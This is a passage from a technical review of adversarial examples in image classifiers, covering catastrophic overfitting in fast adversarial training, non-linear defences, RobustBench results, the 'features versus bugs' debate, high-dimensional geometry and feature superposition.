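| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
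| Low curvature and slope penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Cutting a network's curvature to a quarter without changing its slope raised robustness by about two points, while penalizing the slope raised it by more than twenty. The slope penalty also lowered curvature, but by less than in the first network, so the smaller slope must account for most of the gain. CURE reduced the slope exactly as much as the slope penalty did and gave almost the same robustness, so its success in 2018 is weak evidence for the curvature explanation.

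The perturbation sizes fit the linear explanation well. Lowering accuracy to about 38% took a perturbation of 0.1 in the standard network and 0.2 in the network with the slope penalty. The slope was 2.2 times smaller in the penalized network, and in a linear network with unchanged margins, that would make the perturbation needed to cause an error 2.2 times as large.

Curvature matters more for longer perturbations, as expected, since its effect grows with the square of the perturbation's length. Among the networks with small slopes, lowering curvature added 2.3 points at length 0.1 and 4.6 points at length 0.2. The usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 allows perturbations of length up to 1.74, almost nine times the longest tested here, and the relative importance of slope and curvature could be different at that length.

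Normalised curvature is also an imperfect measure of linearity, because it depends on the scale of the logits. In an exactly linear two-class network that is confident of its answer, the normalised curvature of the loss is almost equal to the slope of the margin. Doubling every logit therefore roughly doubles the normalised curvature, even though the network stays linear and its answers don't change. Part of the drop in the low-curvature network's normalised curvature may therefore come from smaller logits rather than more linear ones.

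Srinivas and colleagues also found that the gradients were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while normalised curvature was about the same on both. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly found that gradients shrink on training images and grow on test images.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on FGSM examples as a defence in 2014. This takes much less computation than training on PGD examples because each attack needs only one gradient. It often works for a while, but then the network abruptly starts to misclassify almost every PGD example while remaining robust to FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

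Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 during such a collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the bound. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

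FGSM training rewards any change that makes the single step harmless. The network can become flatter, which is real robustness, or its gradient can turn so sharply that the step goes in a useless direction, which is gradient masking. In this case, training produced the flatter network first and the masked one later. After the collapse, the network was highly non-linear over the distance of the attack, but PGD still defeated it completely. So a network can be vulnerable within the usual bound without being locally linear over it.

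Qin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the number of attack steps used in training. With one or two steps, the tangent error $\gamma$ was around 10 and robust accuracy was 0%. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Two-step training with LLR, even without the slope term, gave 44.5% robust accuracy.

A popular remedy starts each FGSM step from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this prevents the problem only for smaller perturbations. It worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. They attributed its benefit to shorter perturbations, over which the linear approximation is more accurate. With the recommended settings, a random start followed by clipping typically changes each pixel by about 7/255. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well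 as the random start, with 45.35% robust accuracy against 45.60%. Plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255 reached 36.35%.

### One filter is enough

Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a CNN with a single convolutional layer and four filters, which is small enough to inspect. After the collapse, one filter had become a version of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Only that filter's weights kept growing. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

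On a clean image, the filter's output plus its bias was negative at most positions, so most of its ReLUs were off and contributed nothing to the gradient. A little noise switched on nearly half of them. The gradient at the clean image therefore left out most of the units that would be active on the perturbed image. In ordinary training, linear backpropagation recovers some of this missing information by ignoring the ReLUs in later layers.

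Randomly initialised networks do not have this problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that gradient alignment is at least 0.5 for a wide single-layer CNN with random weights, and their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. This fits the theorems about near-linear random networks and explains why FGSM training succeeds at first. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

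They turned the measurement into a penalty, GradAlign, equal to 1 minus the gradient alignment. Unlike CURE, it depends only on the direction of the gradient, so a network can't reduce it simply by shrinking its slopes. Combined with FGSM training, it prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255. GradAlign keeps the tangent accurate, while training on the FGSM examples makes the network flat. Under AutoAttack, their network has 43.93% robust accuracy, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, though its clean accuracy is lower (79.84% against 87.14%).

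### The collapse in slow motion

*SORA* (2026) describes the collapse as more common with single-step training but not limited to it, and sorts the remedies by whether they add randomness, penalise unusual examples or adapt the step size. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it had used for several classes at once. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to a backdoor trigger, a planted signal that a network learns to react to. The last two accounts are compatible with a sharp drop in linearity, since they concern what the network has learned and not the shape of its loss function.

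*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed timeline. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples and saved its weights every 100 batches, along with their running average. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

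Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along this path, but robust accuracy fell by about 70%. So the loss gives ordinary FGSM training almost no signal to move the weights back toward the averaged ones.

Finer measurements show that accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped only after the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions had fallen from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. This order supports the view that lost linearity leads to the collapse in robustness, though the same drift in the weights could cause both. Under a weaker PGD attack with three small steps, robustness appeared to rise, to 86%. Images with small margins tended to fail first.

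Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. It did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, whose running average eventually drifts too. It worked with a training method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images, which discourages steep slopes. With this method, the reset reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to none, and the runs with the reset averaged 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy.

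### Do more non-linear units help?

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that better defences might need models that are more non-linear, and pointed to radial basis function (RBF) networks, which make confident predictions only near familiar examples. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) puts RBF units in the last layer of a deep network and lets the network reject an input when no unit responds strongly enough. With rejection allowed, the network resisted several attacks, and relatively few adversarial examples transferred between it and ordinary CNNs.

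The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested had very little confidence in its mistakes, so a confidence threshold would reject most of them. Refusing to answer is useful, but the attacker would still have prevented a correct answer, which is a failure under robust accuracy.

RBF units are also hard to test because their output is almost constant far from their centres, so the gradient there is close to zero. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) trains a variant of these units with "pseudoderivatives", artificial slopes that replace the true ones. If the true gradient is too weak for training, it is probably of little use to an attacker as well. A fair test therefore has to let the attacker use the pseudoderivatives too.

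Dense associative memories, another strongly non-linear design, compare an input with stored patterns and raise each match to a power, so that at high powers only the closest patterns count. *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017) argued that they are robust to adversarial inputs. According to *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024), Krotov and Hopfield's MNIST experiments with low powers produced speckled, almost random images that the model classified with great confidence, much as deep networks do. However, MNIST is an easy case for a non-linear defence because simply thresholding its pixels can remove small changes.

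In *FP-nets as novel deep networks inspired by vision*, Grüning, Martinetz and Barth (2022) added non-linearity to ordinary CNNs by multiplying the outputs of pairs of filters. An ordinary unit responds just as strongly when anything perpendicular to its weights is added to its preferred pattern, so it can respond strongly to images that look nothing like that pattern. A product unit responds less when the input departs from its preferred pattern in certain perpendicular directions, and the drop is larger when its two filters are less alike. Replacing a few blocks of ResNet-50 with such units lowered its ImageNet error from 23.61% to 23.24%, and Grüning and colleagues report that networks with product units were less sensitive to adversarial attacks.

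However, greater selectivity does not stop small changes aligned with the filters' weights from adding up. An attacker can match the signs of both filters at once. If a perturbation raises each filter's output by 10%, the product of the two outputs rises by 21%, before any later normalisation. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking lists no RBF network, dense associative memory or FP-net, so their gains have not faced the kind of test that several other non-linear defences failed.

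### Gains that disappeared under stronger attacks

One of those defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can change which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to the output for nearby inputs. RobustBench first measured 18.50% robust accuracy for such a network. Adding more restarts of a random-search attack and one more gradient attack lowered this to 7.40%. A different k-winners-take-all network had 0.16% robust accuracy under an attack designed for this defence.

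*MeanSparse* (2024) targets the accumulation of small changes more directly. It inserts an operator before every activation function in a CNN that has already had adversarial training. The operator replaces values close to their channel's average with that average, so small changes to them have no effect. This also makes their gradient zero, so RobustBench used attacks that run the operator normally in the forward pass but substitute a usable gradient for it in the backward pass.

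The table compares the original networks with their altered versions, one of which adds a block based on differential equations. RobustBench also tested that version on adversarial examples made for the original network. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate ranking for that dataset.

| Addition | Images | Original network | Altered network, AutoAttack | Altered network, strongest attack |
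|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but each network was slightly less robust than the original once the attack took the addition into account. These cases show that blocking small changes inside a network is not enough if an attacker can find where the changes still get through, and that AutoAttack alone can miss gradient masking. Other non-linear units may not fail in the same way.

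### How robust are the best CNNs?

In April 2026, a wide ResNet ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which studied how robustness grows with network size, data and computing power. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust network, with 75.28%, but that figure was measured with AutoAttack, before the stronger attack was used.

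The scaling study also found signs that accuracy on attacked images has a ceiling below 100%. People failed to recognise many of the attacked images that the best network got wrong. Some perturbations within the usual bound therefore seem to change what the picture shows, and no classifier should be expected to give those images their original labels.

Robust networks are still less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on such images than normally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

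The methods that directly promote linearity are now far down the ranking, with LLR at 52.84%, GradAlign at 43.93% and CURE at 38.50%. This is not a fair test of linearity, because these networks are older and mostly smaller, and adversarial training promotes linearity too. But something else has clearly helped since then. Every CIFAR-10 network above 70% used adversarial training with at least 50 million synthetic images, and the top one used 300 million.

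## Is the cause in the training data?

Networks trained on extra images are more robust to adversarial examples, which suggests that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the network. Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that linear behaviour is not enough to cause adversarial examples, because a linear classifier can be vulnerable on one set of images and robust on another.

Their clearest case uses images whose left half is noise and whose right half is black or white, depending on the class. The smallest change that brings such an image to the linear classifier's decision boundary turns the right half mid-grey, and a person would also place the result between the two classes. Doubling the change produces a genuine image of the other class. Small changes to the right half's 5,000 pixels do add up in this classifier, but the evidence for the correct class adds up over the same pixels,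 so a faint perturbation can't outweigh it.

Tanay and Griffin also doubted that the linear classifiers for handwritten 3s and 7s show what goes wrong in deep networks. The perturbations that fool these classifiers are easy to see and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the one that fools GoogLeNet is invisible in the panda image and looks like fine-grained noise on its own. Goodfellow and colleagues had not seen a resemblance to the digits in their own perturbation, perhaps because FGSM keeps only the sign of each weight. FGSM changes a pixel that the classifier barely uses as much as one in the middle of a stroke, while Tanay and Griffin changed each pixel in proportion to its weight.

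### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. Its weight vector points along the line joining the two averages. Let $\theta$ be the angle between this line and the weights that some other linear classifier has learned. If the averages are a distance $D$ apart and the boundary passes midway between them, each average is

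$$\frac{D}{2}\cos\theta$$

from the boundary. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, this distance shrinks to zero. The classifier can still separate the classes, as long as the images hardly vary in the direction in which the boundary tilts.

For example, suppose the data have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the class averages are at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Within each class, the standard deviation is 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0.001 for $x_2$. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ gets 2.28% of the points wrong, and its boundary is at distance 1 from each average. Tilting the weights by 89 degrees, so that the score is about $0.017x_1+x_2$, raises the error rate only to 2.35%, because $x_2$ is almost always close to zero and $x_1$ still determines the predicted class. But the boundary is now only 0.017 from each average. An attacker can reach it from an average by changing $x_2$ by 17 times its standard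 deviation, which moves the point to where there are no training data.

If the data do not vary at all in some direction, as with the difference between a pixel and its copy, tilting the decision boundary along that direction does not reduce accuracy. In Tanay and Griffin's calculation, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, and turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the classifications.

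Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilting to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set that do not recur in new images. They replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise and kept the labels, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% errors on new images. A support vector machine that tolerated some training errors tilted by about 3 degrees and stayed robust. One that had to fit every training image tilted by 87 degrees and was fooled by faint, noise-like perturbations similar to the one that fooled GoogLeNet. Both classifiers are exactly linear and learned from the same images, so linearity can't explain the difference.

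On the real digits, weakening the penalty on large weights increased the angle from 4 to 83 degrees, and test errors were lowest at a setting in between. Some tilt therefore improves accuracy, because it lets the classifier use differences that the class averages don't capture. Further tilt only fits chance patterns in the training data. Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks have this harmful tilt and that a suitable penalty might remove it, but they did not know how to design one. Even for linear classifiers, the usual penalty worked only on raw pixels. After a standard rescaling that gave the data equal variance in every direction, a classifier with 1.5% test errors changed its answer for a perturbation of length about $10^{-18}$.

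These results refute the claim that linearity alone is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but they fit aligned accumulation well. In a tilted classifier, small changes add up, and the margin they have to exceed is small partly because of the tilt.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the vulnerability comes largely from patterns that also predict the label on new images. Overfitting can't account for such patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

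$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every image in the worst way:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

The two-coordinate example includes a useful but non-robust feature if the second coordinate averages 0.002 in one class and −0.002 in the other, instead of zero in both. After scaling, both coordinates have a usefulness of 0.89. If an attacker can change either one by 0.01, the first coordinate's usefulness stays at 0.89, but the second's falls to −3.6, which means it strongly indicates the wrong class.

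The most accurate linear classifier weights each coordinate by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. It gives the second coordinate 500 times the weight of the first. Errors fall from 2.28% to 0.23%, but the boundary is now only 0.004 from each class average. The boundary tilts here because training that rewards only accuracy favours this classifier. Ilyas and colleagues analysed the general version of this model, with two Gaussian classes, and proved that, for a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

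"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" looked for non-robust features in photographs by building training sets in which the features a person would recognise were useless or misleading. For one set, the researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class at random, and used PGD to perturb the image, with a 2-norm of at most 0.5, until a normally trained ResNet-50 assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class. To a person, the images look like ordinary photographs with random labels. A new network trained on them still classified 63.3% of the original, unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the original images and 10% for guessing.

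In a harsher version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every picture of one class got the same wrong label. Anything a person would recognise in the images was now paired with the wrong label, yet the new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. On photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed labels.

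A second network learned to classify new photographs from PGD perturbations computed on another network. This is strong evidence that the perturbations contain information about the classes, because the second network could not have learned this from perturbations that exploited only accidents of the first network's training.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took a randomly chosen photograph and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original image. They gave the result the original image's label. As a control, they did the same with a normally trained network. The table shows how networks trained on each version did on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

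| Training | Unaltered images | 2-norm up to 0.25 | 2-norm up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a normal network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt images therefore gave a CNN some robustness without changing its layers or its loss. The near-linear design of CNNs can't alone explain this. However, the rebuilt images gave only part of the robustness that adversarial training gives, so changing the data in this way did not remove the whole weakness.

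Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples transfer because different networks come to resemble the same linear classifier. Ilyas and colleagues suggest instead that the networks learn the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the fixed-label images, and the designs that learned most from them were fooled most often by adversarial examples made for ResNet-50.

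### Features or bugs?

The online journal *Distill* published six replies in August 2019, with answers from Ilyas and colleagues. In one of them, Gabriel Goh pointed out that robust features in the random-label experiment start out unrelated to the labels, and that even a small perturbation can push those features slightly towards the target class. A network might then learn from robust features after all.

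Ilyas and colleagues had measured something close to this by building the same training sets with an adversarially trained network. The random-label version then gave 25.2% test accuracy, well above chance, so part of the 63.3% may come from leakage. The fixed-label version gave 5.8%. Leakage is a much smaller problem there because the robust features already point to the wrong label and a small perturbation can't reverse them, which makes the 43.7% from the original fixed-label set better evidence than the 63.3%.

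Eric Wallace's reply showed that networks can learn from many kinds of wrongly labelled data, and that one even learned to read digits by training on pictures of clothing. The second network may therefore simply be copying the first. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that this describes what happens, but didn't accept it as an objection. They argued that a network that copies another's use of a green background to recognise frogs will do well on new photographs only if green backgrounds really do go with frogs.

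The most important challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed adversarial examples without useful features. Nakkiran trained one ResNet18 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. Each perturbation had to push the target network towards a chosen wrong class $t$ while the other ten kept giving the correct answer $y$:

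$$\min_{\delta}\; L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

With a max-norm bound of 8/255, this fooled the target network on 98.6% of attempts, about as often as PGD did. But the perturbations transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with these perturbations. The network trained in that experiment classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and gave 75.9% of them the label of the next class. It had learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels, and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

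Even with ordinary PGD, Nakkiran's results were weaker than those of Ilyas and colleagues. Under the max-norm bound, 23.7% of the new network's answers were correct and 40.4% followed the shifted labels, compared with 43.7% and 16.2% in the original experiment. The details of the attack and the training evidently affect which kind of feature a network relies on more.

Nakkiran also produced a fragile network from data with no fragile patterns. Each image was all black or all white, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. For a ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered the classification of almost every test image. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. This result in a CNN closely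 resembles Tanay and Griffin's result for half-noise images with 5% corruption. In both, fitting a few examples that contradict the pattern brings the boundary close to all the other examples.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. Fixing a network's bugs would not remove those examples, they argued. They added that Nakkiran's results support their explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since perturbations without useful features also failed to fool other networks. Both points are fair, but if bugs are common too, as Nakkiran's results suggest, removing non-robust features from the data would not eliminate adversarial examples either.

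### Tests from 2026

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. They counted a perturbation as using features of the data if it changed the copies' average answer as much as replacing the image with one from the other class would, and as a bug if it left that answer almost unchanged.

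On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a large share of the successful attacks when the perturbations were very small, but above a certain size, most attacks used features. The adversarial examples closest to an image are therefore often specific to one network, and reaching a non-robust feature usually takes a larger change. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, and attackers needed a perturbation bound of about 32/255 to alter the features those networks use.

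Small changes to the image also often undo bugs. Crawford and colleagues applied the small crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. Afterwards, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label, but 85.7% of examples built with Nakkiran's method returned to the correct one. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, protected networks specifically against bugs.

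The measure has a weakness, because the copies share the network's design as well as its training data. A pattern that fools all five might come from the design. For instance, small filters push every CNN towards fine-grained patterns. Retraining gives more direct evidence that a pattern carries information about the classes. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the main results of the 2019 retraining experiments. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the random-label test to five collections of medical images, where networks again did better than chance on unaltered images.

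The rebuilt "robust" images have fared less well. Ordinary training on Crawford and colleagues' version gave a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, which would explain much of the gap.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that non-robust features can also cause mistakes without an attacker. They compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the normal network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the robust one was right on 2,140. When they blurred away the finest detail in those 2,140 photographs, the normal network classified 31.8% of them correctly. But when they pasted the fine detail from one of these photographs into another image, the wrong answer carried over only 0.17%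 of the time.

If a network added up the evidence from coarse and fine detail, the pasted detail should push any image towards the same wrong class. The low figure suggests that the effect of fine detail depends heavily on the rest of the image. But both networks had classified the receiving images correctly, probably many of them by too wide a margin for the same push to change the answer. The 2,140 photographs may also include many that were close to a decision boundary, where any small change can alter the answer. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group and brought in nearly as many new ones, as one would expect of borderline cases.

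### Do high-dimensional data make errors unavoidable?

Other explanations attribute adversarial examples to the shape of the data rather than to any particular pattern in them. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

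They proved that some closeness is unavoidable on a sphere. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. With 1% errors, this distance is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. Even if all the errors are in a single cap around one pole, a cap containing 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, and so almost to everything else.

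The bound holds for every classifier, linear or not. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs, which suits the task much better than ReLUs do. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random points but still had adversarial examples. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had none, so the spheres themselves don't make adversarial examples inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to get a near-perfect, robust classifier on the same data. The theorem rules out only a classifier that makes a moderate number of errors, all of them far from most points.

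Shafahi and colleagues proved a stronger kind of result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from this class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within a 2-norm of $\epsilon$, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

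The number $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, so it measures how concentrated the class is. Images of pure random noise would have a density of 1 everywhere. For a class with $U=1$, a perturbation of length 1 is enough for at least 99.97% of images. On a photograph with 150,528 values, that is a typical change of less than 0.003 per value.

But neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were confined to a tenth of its range once the others were known, so that a class filled a share of $10^{-3072}$ of the space. Then $U$ would be at least $10^{3072}$, and the theorem would give no guarantee for perturbations shorter than about 34, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.6 per value. The theorem is also weak for small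 max-norm perturbations, the kind that FGSM uses. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels, which fits their result that enlarging digits does not make robust classification harder.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain that theorems of this kind also rely on different definitions of an adversarial example. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby image that the classifier labels differently, even if the new label is correct. Gilmer and colleagues count only images that the classifier gets wrong.

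Measurements on real images suggest that classifiers could be much more robust. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of hypothetical errors that would cover 1% of MNIST digits and still be 6.59 away from a digit on average. A CNN they trained got only 0.7% of the digits wrong, but its errors were 1.3 away on average. Errors as far away as those in the hypothetical set are possible because digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates how spread out real datasets are and concludes that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

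The low dimensionality of real data may be a separate cause of vulnerability. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that if images lie on a low-dimensional surface in a space with many more dimensions, many directions lead off the surface. A network can classify everything on the surface correctly and still be wrong just beside it. Boundary tilting is a linear example. This argument depends on almost the opposite kind of data from the concentration theorems. It also implies that training is partly responsible, because training could in principle keep the boundary away from the surface.

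### Adding up weak patterns

A non-robust feature in a photograph need not be a single faint pattern. In another of the *Distill* replies, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features among linear ones, $f(x)=a\cdot x/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a\cdot x$ over the data. For these, the usefulness that remains under attack is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{s}.$$

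The first term depends on how well the pattern predicts the label. In the second, $\|a\|_*$ is the dual norm, which for a max-norm attack is the sum of the absolute weights, so this term again reflects aligned accumulation. Dividing by $s$ accounts for how much the pattern varies from image to image, since a pattern that varies little is easy to reverse.

Goh then split CIFAR-10's images of trucks and frogs into directions of variation. The high-frequency directions were both less useful and less robust, and no single direction was clearly useful and non-robust. But Goh could make a useful, non-robust feature by adding up many weak, non-robust directions, each with the sign that agreed with the label.

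Suppose 1,000 independent patterns each have a standard deviation of 0.01 in brightness and are on average 0.0005 brighter or darker depending on the class. One pattern alone gives the right answer 52% of the time. Their sum gives it 94% of the time, because the small differences add up while the random variation mostly cancels. An attacker who shifts every pattern by 0.001 toward the wrong class reduces the accuracy to 6%, because these small shifts add up in the same way.

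Goh noticed that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one also meets the definition of a non-robust feature. The classifier tilted by 89 degrees in the first two-coordinate example is such a mixture. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous, since every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. The fixed-label experiment does distinguish these mixtures from features that are both fragile and useful. If PGD had reversed only the useless part of a mixture, the useful part would still have been paired with the wrong label, and the new network would have failed on ordinary images.

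The data therefore influence which weak patterns receive weight, and a nearly linear network turns small changes in those patterns into a large change in its score. Neither the data nor the linearity is enough alone to make a network vulnerable. Summation did no harm on the half-noise images, where each pixel on the right was strong evidence, and a classifier that ignores weak patterns gives an attacker little to add up. However, ignoring them also makes the classifier less accurate. In the second two-coordinate example, dropping the fragile coordinate increases the boundary's distance from each class average from 0.004 to 1, but makes errors on unaltered points ten times as common.

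## Does the way networks store features create the weakness?

A network that relies on many weak patterns also has to store them. Each layer turns an image into a list of values, and researchers often assume that the layer represents each feature, meaning any pattern the network detects, as a direction in the space of those values. A layer with 100 values has room for only 100 perpendicular directions, but networks often seem to use more features than their layers have values. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes its 1,000 ImageNet class scores (logits) from 512 values, so the directions for the classes can't all be perpendicular. Storing more features than there are perpendicular directions is called superposition, and it causes a change in one feature to affect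 the readings of others.

### Interference is also a sum

Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and let $a_i$ be the strength of that feature in an image. The layer holds $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. The network can read feature $j$ by taking the dot product with its direction:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the feature itself and the second is interference. Interference has the same form as the effect of a perturbation on a linear classifier, with the other features in place of the pixels and the overlaps $v_i\cdot v_j$ in place of the weights.

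Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions stores 401 features in random directions. The overlap between two of them is typically about 0.1 in size, with a mean absolute value of 0.08. If an attacker shifts 400 of the features by 0.05 each, matching the sign of each shift to that feature's overlap with the remaining one, the reading of the remaining feature rises by $400\times0.05\times0.08$, or about 1.6. This is more than it would rise if the feature itself appeared at strength 1. With random signs, the same shifts typically change the reading by only $0.05\times0.1\times\sqrt{400}=0.1$. The ratio of 16 is the same as for a linear classifier with 400 Gaussian weights, so small aligned changes add up among features as they do among inputs to a linear classifier.

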